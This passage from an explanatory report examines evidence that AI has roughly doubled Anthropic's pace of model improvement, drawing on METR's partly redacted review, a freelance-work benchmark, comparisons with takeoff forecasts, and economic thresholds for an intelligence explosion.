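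The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

| How METR estimated the change in pace | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, with other choices of method | – | 1.1–2.9 |
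| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3–3 would not be surprising |

The estimate for all developers is lower. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clearer when the data include unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace.

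METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR was very uncertain about this share and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside evaluator with access to internal data is still a better source than a company's own announcement.

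Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

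### AI in the wider economy

AI's effect on the rest of the economy depends partly on how much paid work it can finish to a professional standard. One benchmark uses real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. Human Progress reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good on 16.1% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best AI reached 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than eight months earlier.

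The best score therefore rose more than sixfold, doubling about every three months. That pace can't last long, because three more doublings would take the score past 100%. The best AI still falls short of the professional on about five projects in six, so a client would have to check everything it delivered. The benchmark also measures what AI can do, not how much work clients give it.

This low score fits the modest growth that most economists forecast. But a fast takeoff would also produce a low score at this stage if AI transforms AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy, as the classic fast-takeoff view predicts. Ordinary output growth would be better evidence against a fast takeoff if it continued for years after AI had clearly surpassed people at most work.

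### Which forecasts fit so far

The measurements count against forecasts that AI would hardly speed up its own development in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above Greenblatt's range, but its estimate of 1.4 times for all developers is much closer to it.

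A comparison with *AI 2027* is harder. Mowshowitz thinks a doubling puts reality several months ahead of the scenario, while its authors estimated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. One difficulty is that the scenario's speed-ups apply to software research, whereas METR measured overall improvement, part of which comes from more chips. Suppose software and chips normally contribute half of progress each. If better software alone caused the doubling, software progress must have tripled. If chips also contributed to the extra improvement, software progress increased by less. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't tell how much came from each.

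The threefold acceleration in METR's 2025 pilot survey also looks more plausible than it did. Experts gave it a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and superforecasters gave it 8%. To match it, the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress would have to become a tripling, last for two years and appear in effective compute instead of benchmark scores. The doubling is already a large part of the required acceleration, but the superforecasters could easily still be right.

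These measurements don't test what the AI Impacts respondents predicted, because the survey's takeoff questions are about what happens after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A researcher can accept that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and still expect decades to pass between HLMI and vastly superhuman AI.

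### The threshold for an explosion

Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), which studies when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI can keep progress accelerating even if companies add no more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

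Crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for a software intelligence explosion. If companies stopped adding staff and chips and the pace of progress still rose by 5% a year, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but the pace would take almost half a century to rise tenfold.

The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show whether r is above or below the threshold of 1. It happened while companies were still adding chips, and it could be either the start of a continuing acceleration or a gain that fades once there is little left to automate. These two possibilities look much the same while the share of automated work is rising quickly, as it is now.

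METR reported seeing no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is evidence against the view that scarce chips have already stopped AI from speeding up research, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a workforce a hundred times as large. A bottleneck may not appear until companies have far more AI researchers than they have chips to run experiments for.

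Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems that do research, so that r and the effect of scarce chips can be estimated properly. Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of these numbers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of its research budget goes to equipment instead of people. If AI is replacing researchers, headcount should matter less to progress and the equipment share should rise. Each measure can mislead by itself. For example, a company might spend a larger share on chips because it is training larger models, even if its researchers work just as before. Tracking how researchers spend their time would help distinguish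 this from automation. Since some figures are commercially sensitive, companies could report them confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.
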